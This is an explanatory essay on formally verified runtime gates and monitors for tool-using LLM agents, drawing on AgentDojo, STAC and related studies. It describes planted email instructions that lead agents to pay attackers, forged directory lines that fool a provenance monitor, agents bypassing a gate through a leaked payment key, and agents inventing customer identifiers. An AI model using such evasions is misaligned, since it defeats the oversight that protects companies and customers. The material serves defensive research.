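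These results concern predicting what a program will do, which many gates do not need to do. David and colleagues show that, in general, no procedure can certify before a tool is installed that it will never attempt a forbidden action. But a gate can let the tool run in a closed environment and block the forbidden action when the tool attempts it. The gate then has to judge only one concrete event, such as a request to a particular server.

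Many practical rules are of this simpler kind. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classified the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks and found that ordinary code could enforce 74% of them. In most cases, the code only had to check a call's arguments, require a fixed format, or include a confirmation step or a response template.

Rules about free text are harder, and some have no clear meaning. *No Attack Required* describes written instructions that require an agent to get "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode" before it destroys anything. An agent that works on its own cannot show a confirmation dialog, so it may treat the condition as met. David and colleagues include checks on message content in their design, but they class them as mitigation. The proof does not cover these checks, though they may stop some attacks.

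Consequences are the hardest thing for a gate to check. Whether the refund went to the right person depends on facts that may never appear in the trace, such as who typed the password.

### Five general rules on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how well conformance to general rules separates attacks from ordinary work. They took all their runs from other researchers' recordings and checked them with MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal rules with time limits.

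Most of the runs came from AgentDojo. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, it contains 123 harmless runs and 6,680 usable runs with a planted attack. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of those. Another 483 attacks came from STAC, a benchmark in which a chain of individually harmless tool calls leads to a harmful last step.

Each of the five rules requires approval before a certain kind of risky action. The rule for destructive actions is

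$$\forall a.\ \text{destructive}(a) \Rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \text{approved}(a)$$

where $\blacklozenge$ means "at some earlier time". The other four cover switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or its settings. Software assigned the labels by searching each tool's name for keywords, so a name containing "delete" counted as destructive and a name containing "confirm" as an approval.

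These are the results, with AgentDojo also broken down by type of task:

| Recorded runs | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% | has no harmless runs |
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| AgentDojo, workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

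For AgentDojo, the middle column counts only attacks that succeeded. The 29.3% is 36 of 123 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 38%. Across the 22 models that AgentDojo covers, the share of successful attacks that the rules flagged ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%.

A gate that blocked every flagged action would have interfered with 19 of the 24 harmless banking runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules are suited to selecting runs for human review but not to blocking. Blocking also works only if a rule fires in time. In 52.4% of GPT-4o's successful attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call. In another 17.7%, it fired only at that call, which is early enough if the gate checks calls before they run.

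Three other monitors, one of them formally verified, flagged the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly. This is strong evidence that the software applied the rules correctly, but it doesn't show that the rules were good, because all four monitors used the same labels.

Kekatos and colleagues also tested the rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that its creators labeled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice, misinformation or private details, and the rules do not cover text.

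### What the missing approvals did

AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals. Each run has a single message from the user, who states the task, and the agent then works alone until it has finished. The user never gets a turn in which to approve anything, and none of the 68 tools provides an approval. The right-hand side of every rule is therefore always false, and the rule reduces to

$$\forall a.\ \neg\,\text{destructive}(a)$$

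The rules against deleting anything or moving money without approval have become outright bans on both. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. The ban on moving money explains the banking results, since both attackers and many ordinary users want the agent to send money.

STAC's users get 2.6 further turns per run on average, but only 3 of the 483 chains contain a user's approval before the harmful step. The attacks work because the agent does not check with the user before that step.

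The benchmarks also record the order of calls but not their times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test rules such as "consent expires after 24 hours". MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. These tests show that the language can express such rules, but they don't measure how many real attacks the rules would catch.

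Approvals are easy to find in recordings from τ-bench, whose agents must ask before they change anything. Of 1,980 runs, 52.5% contain explicit permission from the user before a change. But τ-bench has no labeled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how well the five rules detect attacks.

### Four classes of policy

In two of AgentDojo's banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In one run it pays a supplier's invoice, and in the other it follows an instruction planted in an email and pays the attacker. If the labels are only the tools' names, the two runs have identical labels, so no protocol can block the theft without also blocking the invoice payment. But the account numbers differ. The supplier's number appears in the list of past transactions, while the attacker's appears only in the text of the email.

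Kekatos and colleagues sort policies by the information they depend on:

- An **action-local** policy depends only on the current call. Without approvals in the trace, all five general rules fall into this class.
- A **relational history-dependent** policy compares the call with earlier data, for example the payee with past payees.
- A **metric history-dependent** policy also uses the time that has passed, as with consent that expires.
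- A **content-semantic** policy concerns the meaning of free text, which their monitor cannot judge. About 29% of the STAC cases involve such content.

To test the relational class, they replaced the general rule about money with a rule about payees:

$$\forall p.\ \text{transfer}(p) \Rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \text{known\_payee}(p)$$

A payee counts as known if the account number appeared earlier in the run in a field for senders or recipients. A similar rule for emails required the recipient to appear in a contact field. Each row in this table is a single rule, so the banking figures differ from those for all five rules together:

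| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: money moved without approval | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| Banking: money sent to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| Workspace: data sent out without approval | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| Workspace: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

The numbers of harmless runs are small. When Kekatos and colleagues pooled the runs of all the recorded models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs. It could not add any, because it fires only where the general rule would also fire.

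### Provenance that an attacker can write

The payee rule depends on where the account number came from, but attackers can write some of the text that ends up in the trace. Kekatos and colleagues took the successful attacks that the two new rules had flagged and added one line to each run. When the line presented the attacker's account number or email address as a directory entry, the monitor treated the attacker as known in 94.0% of the 403 banking runs and 99.0% of the 203 workspace runs. Mentioning the same details in an ordinary sentence had no effect, because the software only searched for fields in a certain format.

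The monitor resisted the planted lines when it accepted a value only from the answer to a lookup that the agent actually made. Accepting a value from any tool result did not protect it, because the planted line was itself a forged tool result. Under the stricter rule, the planted lines did not fool the monitor in any run, and the rates of detected attacks and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who can also forge the lookup, or who controls the tool that answers it, could still fool the monitor.

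Without the planted lines, the weak and strong versions of the rule produce the same verdict on every run. A developer who tests a gate only on ordinary traffic, or only on attackers who don't know about it, would therefore not discover which version is in use.

Kekatos and colleagues propose three further conditions. A trusted contact must have existed before the session began, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must have explicit confirmation. They could not test these conditions because the recordings lack the necessary information.

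### Twelve fields for each event

To make such rules testable, Kekatos and colleagues propose that every recorded event include twelve fields:

| Fields | What a rule can use them for |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | To let approvals expire and limit how often something happens |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | To identify who did what, and with which tool |
| `object`, `recipient` | To connect an approval or a lookup to the thing or person affected |
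| `source`, `trust_domain` | To separate data from trusted systems from text that an outsider could have written |
| `approval_id` | To match an action with one particular approval |
| `session_id` | To check whether a contact existed before this session |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | To check what the action changed |

The three attack benchmarks record tools and actions and, in some runs, objects and recipients. None of them records real timestamps, approval or session identifiers, states or trust domains. Software that runs an agent has all this information at each call, so recording it would take little work. But the `approval_id` field stays empty if the user never has a chance to approve anything, so a benchmark also needs conversations in which the agent can ask the user for approval.

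The schema has no separate field for the wording of a message, so two emails to the same customer, one containing a receipt and the other a stranger's address, could produce identical records.

### Labels from a language model

The natural response to the indistinguishability result is to use more detailed labels. Each added detail can separate some harmful behavior from a harmless one, as the payee's account number did. The obvious way to get more detail from free text is to have a language model read the messages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes TemporalGuard, a system that turns each message of a conversation into yes-or-no facts and then checks rules about their order.

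In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) present evidence that this division of labor works. They had language models search the logs of other agents for violations of rules about order, such as "deliver package 1 before package 3". Some models judged the whole log by themselves. Others only labeled the events, and a program then checked the order. Even small models that only labeled events outperformed the largest models that judged alone. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty was keeping track of the order. In a separate test, the models had to decide whether one event was eventually followed by another. Small models started to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart. Frontier models handled this rule well, but on a more complex rule their accuracy fell as the distance grew.

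Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts are correct "given a perfect labeling function". A model is not a perfect labeler, and its errors carry over into the guarantee. Let $\lambda^*$ be the correct labeling and $\hat\lambda$ the model's. The gate ensures only that $\hat\lambda(b) \in L$. If the model labels each event wrongly with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then for a run of $n$ events

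$$\Pr[\lambda^*(b) \notin L]\ \le\ \Pr[\hat\lambda(b) \ne \lambda^*(b)]\ \le\ n\varepsilon$$

If the model mislabels 1% of events and each run has 20 events, up to 20% of runs could break the protocol without the gate detecting it. The actual share is probably lower, since many errors make no difference or lead the gate to block something harmless. But an error rate measured on ordinary messages may not hold against an attacker, who can keep rewording a message until the model mislabels it.

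Alamdari and colleagues warn that overconfidence in monitors could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems. Output constraints can also be misused, because a gate enforces a malicious rule as reliably as a good one.

Simple labelers make mistakes too. The keyword list that Kekatos and colleagues first used to detect approvals included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matches "slack". So 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` counted as approvals, and each switched off all five rules for the rest of its run. Fixing this raised the share of successful Slack attacks that the rules flagged from 40.3% to 63.9%. Some doubtful approvals still count under the corrected list. In one STAC attack, the agent calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes something. The rules don't flag this attack because the tool's name counts as approval, even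 though the agent itself called the tool.

Correctly assigned labels can also be corrupted before they reach the monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) introduces a logic for events that get lost, repeated, altered or swapped, and for determining which rules a monitor can still check reliably. For the rule "no payment without approval", a repeated approval is harmless, but a lost approval makes the gate block a payment that was approved. If a payment is swapped with a later approval, the log shows the approval first and the monitor misses the violation.

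A labeler could also abstain when it is uncertain and leave the decision to a person. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a monitor designed to include a classifier that can abstain and has a known limit on its error rate. The tests used a simple keyword search instead, so they provide no evidence about how well such a classifier would work.

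## What a checkable guarantee assumes

Mislabeled events are one of several ways in which a gate can work as designed and still let harm through. The others become visible once the guarantee is written as a conditional. No run does anything that the authors of the rules meant to forbid, provided that all of these conditions hold:

- Coverage: every act that the rules govern passes through the gate.
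- Correct gate: the gate lets through only what the specification allows.
- Accurate state: the gate's record of events matches what has happened.
- Reliable tools: each tool does what its contract says.
- Right specification: the specification forbids everything its authors meant to forbid.

If every action the rules govern passes through the gate, and the gate works correctly, the trace in its log conforms to the specification. If the gate's record of the state is also accurate and the tools are reliable, the real events conform too. The specification must also capture what the company wanted. Finally, the rules must be enforceable, so they can't require the gate to stop events outside its control, such as a clock tick or a customer's message.

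### What an outsider has to inspect

None of these conditions is about the model. An auditor can check most of them by inspecting the gate, the specification and the log, which are far easier to examine than a language model. If the company replaces the refund agent's model next month, its tests of the old model's behavior will be out of date, but the results will still hold because the gate enforces the same rules.

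*SoK* calls a record a "warrant" if it is separate from a system's verdict and others can check it on its own. A record qualifies if a second, independent tool could check it. A gate's log qualifies because anyone with the log and the specification can run another monitor on them and compare the verdicts.

European law creates some demand for such evidence. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo yearly independent audits, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be assessed in advance. Ferrando suggests that regulators may ask for formal monitors combined with statistical evidence. Certification rules would first have to accept evidence that a company gathers while the system runs.

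### Every relevant act passes through the gate

Suppose the company gives the refund agent a command line for reading order files, and one of those files contains the key to the payment service. The agent can then pay a customer by contacting the service directly. The gate's log shows no violation, because the payment never reached the gate.

An auditor can detect payments that bypassed the gate by comparing the log with the bank's list of payments, which the company can't edit. Any payment missing from the log bypassed the gate. To rule out future bypasses, the auditor has to find out which programs hold the payment key. Ideally, only the gate does. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also calls for software outside the agent to intercept every tool call before it runs.

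If the developer has fixed an agent's workflow in advance, a program can check whether any path through it skips a required step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes one such program, AgentProof, which turns a workflow into a graph and checks the graph against rules. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed a rule about human approval and 27% had structural defects. The check takes less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes, but it can't be used on an agent that chooses its steps as it goes.

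### The gate implements the specification

A programmer might implement the specification incorrectly by making the gate look up approvals by customer instead of by order. If a customer with two open orders then gets approval for an $80 refund on one of them, the gate also lets the agent pay $80 on the other, even though the specification forbids that payment.

An auditor can run the log through a second monitor that somebody else wrote. That monitor flags the payment, and the disagreement exposes the mistake. But this finds only mistakes that affected a recorded run, whereas a proof about the gate's code covers every possible run.

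VeriMon is a monitor with such a proof. It reads a stream of timestamped events and decides at every point whether they satisfy a formula in first-order temporal logic with time limits, the same kind Kekatos and colleagues used for their approval rules. Joshua Schneider and Traytel (2019), in *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, verified the algorithm in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. (Joshua Schneider is not the Schneider who introduced security automata.) Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, extracted a runnable program from this work. They also ran different monitors on the same inputs to find discrepancies in their output.

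The first version handled only part of the logic and lacked the optimizations needed to run at an acceptable speed. *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* (2020) presents a successor that can express everything MonPoly, the established unverified monitor, can. The successor supports sums, which are needed for rules such as "refunds may total at most $5,000 a day".

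The proof covers the step from events and a formula to a verdict. The code that turns a tool call into an event, and the code that blocks the call after a bad verdict, need their own checks.

Another option is to leave the monitor unverified and check a proof of each verdict. The monitor WhyMon outputs every verdict with a proof tree. For a payment that breaks the approval rule, the tree would record that event 3 is a payment and that neither event 1 nor event 2 is an approval. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* provides a program, itself proved correct, that checks these trees. Even if WhyMon has bugs, the checker will not accept a wrong verdict, because no valid tree exists for one.

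### Proofs are getting cheaper

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that when a language model writes proofs, it doesn't matter if it produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Proofs about real software used to take experts years. The verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years.

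The proofs cover 239 of the project's test programs. Each proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input up to 64 MB, not only on the inputs tried in testing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that these results hold within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so the proofs don't cover differences between that model and a real machine.

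The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 1.5 million lines per library. Nobody will read that much. To rely on the proofs, a reader only needs to understand the statements that Claude proved and trust the proof checker.

The refund agent's gate would be a small program, so a proof about it should now be practical. The proof would have to show that the gate allows only what the specification allows. Proving that the gate never crashes would not be enough, since a gate that lets every payment through may never crash.

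The newsletter *Can We Secure AI with Formal Methods* (2025) reports a benchmark in which models had to write programs and prove them correct. Off-the-shelf models succeeded in 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 82% in Dafny. The success rate in Dafny on the easier task of verification alone had risen from 68% to 96% within a year, so the figures for the combined task are probably out of date.

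### The gate's state matches the world

Many models can request several tool calls in one turn. If the gate checks them in parallel, a single approval can lead to two payments:

1. The automaton is in *approved*, and the model requests `pay(80)` twice.
2. The gate checks one request against *approved* and allows it.
3. Before that payment has finished and changed the state, the gate checks the other request, also against *approved*, and allows it too.
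4. The customer receives $160.

The proof of the gate's guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes that each check accounts for every event the gate has already admitted, and the check on the second request left one out. To prevent this, the gate has to check a call and update its state in a single step that no other call can interrupt. Sikaroudi's library avoids the problem by allowing only one call at a time.

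Timeouts can cause the same damage. Suppose the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. If the gate treats the missing reply as a failure and stays in *approved*, the model can pay again. If it treats every missing reply as a success, some customers will never get their money. A better design gives each approved refund its own number and has the payment service reject a second payment with the same number.

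In a test system, an auditor can send two payments at the same time or cut the connection during a payment, then compare the gate's state with the account balance. Timing errors may show up only once in thousands of attempts, so the auditor should also read the code that updates the state.

### Tools keep to their contracts

Under the refund agent's contract for `pay(80)`, the customer receives 80 dollars. After an update, the payment service uses the currency in the customer's profile. A customer in London then receives 80 pounds, but the gate's log is the same as before.

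An auditor can call each tool with known inputs in a test account, compare the results with the contract, and repeat the tests whenever a supplier changes the tool. The gate can also check results during a run. Soteria, for example, aborts after a result violates a contract.

Some contracts concern what a tool does with data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, includes only a few optional hints in its tool descriptions and advises developers to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose mandatory labels for what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A gate could then block private data from reaching any tool labeled "external write".

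These labels are only as reliable as the supplier that writes them. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust labels on its own tools. For other tools, they suggest limiting agents to trusted vendors or requiring certification. It may eventually be possible to verify some labels against a tool's code.

### The specification says what its authors meant

Suppose the company's policy requires a manager's approval for refunds over $500, but the specification applies this limit to each payment. The agent can then refund $900 on one order in two payments of $450 without asking a manager. A proof about the gate can't reveal this mistake, because it takes the specification as given.

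One way to find missing rules is to start from possible harms instead of the policy's wording. Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used in aviation and other high-risk fields to find hazards in how the parts of a system interact. Their example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works properly.

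The analysis goes through these steps:

1. List the people whom the agent affects, directly or indirectly. Here they are the user and the other people at the meeting.
2. List what each of them values and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others value timely news, so another loss is a late notice.
3. Find behavior that could cause each loss, such as putting private details in an email.
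4. Decide which losses are important enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
5. Turn the requirements into specifications about tool calls and data.

| Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|
| Emails about an event contain only essential details, and nothing private unless the user authorizes it | All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient |
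| After changing an event, the agent promptly informs all other attendees | Directly after each change, the agent sends one email to every attendee |

For the refund agent, defining the loss as "the company pays more than it owes" would suggest limiting total refunds per order, which would also cover the split payment.

The last step can still lose part of the meaning. The rule about informing attendees doesn't cover the email's contents, so an email with the wrong time satisfies it.

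Doshi and colleagues checked their design with Alloy, a program that searches all runs of a simplified model up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found runs in which private data leaked into an email. With the rules and the required user confirmations, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and inform the participants. The search doesn't cover longer runs, and it assumes the privacy labels are correct. The researchers don't measure whether STPA finds hazards that a careful reading of the policy would miss.

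Any formal rule also reflects a choice about whose interests to protect. Alamdari and colleagues warn of the "formalism trap", in which a formula replaces a social concept, such as fairness, that it can't fully express.

### Translating policy text into logic

A company can have a language model translate its written policy into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that leading models write grammatically valid temporal formulas more than 90% of the time. Measuring whether the formulas have the right meaning is much harder, because someone has to supply correct ones for comparison.

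The survey's only figures on meaning come from a benchmark called Planetarium. A model reads a description of a planning task and writes it in PDDL, a formal language for such tasks. A program checks whether the result is valid PDDL and whether it is equivalent to a reference version:

| Model | Valid PDDL | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without examples | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Best model trained for the task | not given | 34.2% |

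About three quarters of GPT-4o's valid outputs therefore described the wrong task. A verifier given such a description can correctly report finding no violation and still give false assurance.

These numbers are weak evidence about refund policies, because GPT-4o is an old model and a planning task describes a starting situation and a goal, not rules of conduct. The shop rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated for Agent-C are closer to the refund case, and they worked as well as handwritten ones. The model's drafts for Soteria are also closer, but they needed correcting by hand. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks.

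Some systems ask the user about ambiguous passages, and others split long requirements into simpler parts. Both methods reduce errors but don't guarantee a correct translation, so someone who understands the policy has to check the result.

That person doesn't need to read logic if a program can turn the rules into examples. The refund agent's automaton allows exactly three complete traces, and a manager can read all of them in a minute. For larger automata, the company can have two models translate the policy independently. A standard algorithm then checks whether the two automata allow the same traces and, if they don't, returns a shortest trace that only one of them allows. The company might then ask the manager, "May the agent pay $450 twice on one order without asking you?" This method misses any mistake that both translations share.

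### Can a model judge the traces instead?

A company could skip the translation by asking a model to check the log against the written policy. In the May 2026 experiments by Alamdari and colleagues, models found violations less accurately this way than a formal monitor that used a model only to label events.

The logs came from delivery, cooking and science tasks. The same formal monitor, given perfect labels, produced the correct answers, so it could lose points only through labeling errors. In the delivery task, the labels were right only 77% to 79% of the time, but the combined system still did better than the models that judged alone.

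The researchers also used artificial traces of random events, such as "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", to isolate the problem of order. The simple rule was that one event must eventually follow another. The complex rule described a branching sequence that starts with a toucan, then a crane or a pelican, and continues through several more choices until a deer appears. Half of the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time.

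| What the researchers varied | Range | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the events | 1 to 1,000 steps | Small models fell to near chance, frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse too, and small models fell to chance |
| Number of rules to check at once | 1 to 20 | Small models got clearly worse | Frontier models got worse too |
| Number of things described in each step | one or more | Small models got worse, frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse too |

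More precise wording didn't reliably help the models. They did about as well with an informal sentence, even when the precise one came with the formula.

The experiments don't fully separate these causes. Traces got longer as the distance between the events grew, so length alone may explain some of the decline. In the test of several complex rules at once, the average distance rose from about 23 steps with one rule to about 117 with five, so distance may explain part of that drop.

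The models are also old. The strongest were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none could use tools. A current model with a code interpreter could write a short program to check the order, but that program would then be the monitor, and someone would have to check it.

A formal monitor doesn't have trouble with distance because it keeps only what remains to be satisfied. The monitor that Alamdari and colleagues built rewrites the formula after every event. Take the rule that no payment may happen until there is an approval, written $\neg\text{pay}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{approve}$. The rewriting rule for "until" is

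$$\text{prg}(\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}\,\varphi_2) = \text{prg}(\varphi_2) \vee \big(\text{prg}(\varphi_1) \wedge \varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}\,\varphi_2\big)$$

where $\text{prg}$ gives what a formula still requires after the current event. After a proposal, $\text{prg}(\text{approve})$ is false and $\text{prg}(\neg\text{pay})$ is true, so the formula stays as it was. It would still be the same after a thousand such events. An approval makes it true, and a payment before any approval makes it false, which is a violation.

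This monitor also records each event that changed the formula, so an auditor can repeat the calculation. When a model labels a log "compliant", the auditor has no comparable record, because any explanation the model adds may misrepresent how it reached that verdict.

Models can still support a formal monitor. Alamdari and colleagues sampled an agent's possible next steps, up to three ahead, and had the monitor check them for violations. When the risk was high, the system reminded the agent of the rule, chose among alternative actions or switched to a more cautious model. At least one of these methods reduced violations for every model in every environment, without a significant loss in task performance. Ferrando accepts predictions from models only if the system can discard unreliable ones and fall back on ordinary monitoring.

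### Where the chain from policy to enforcement breaks

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* surveys 38 studies and finds weaknesses at every stage from written policy to formal rule, check and intervention. It gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest of four certainty ratings, mostly because each depends on one or two studies in a narrow field. When three of the researchers repeated the search in September 2026, they found ten relevant studies that the original search had missed.

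The survey identifies specification as the main bottleneck, because a wrong formula undermines everything that depends on it. Checking before execution is also difficult for long plans. The verified systems in the survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while some software tasks take hundreds. Methods that check a whole workflow need it in advance, but most agents choose their steps as they go. Monitors that check each action as it comes don't have this problem, but their guarantees cover only one or a few steps at a time.

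Blocking an action often leaves the task unfinished. *The Verifier Tax* tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 90% of closely related tasks under Soteria's gate, so the low figure may be due as much to weak models as to blocking.

Rules about the order of calls don't stop agents from inventing user identifiers, as the agents in that study did. If the refund agent makes up a customer number that happens to belong to someone else, it can look up that customer, propose a refund and get it approved, all in the right order. The survey compared seven systems for checking or enforcing rules. Six did not check whether identifiers were genuine, and the seventh, Agent-C, checked only partly. The survey proposes comparing every identifier with a trusted list before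 the call runs, which none of the systems it covers does.
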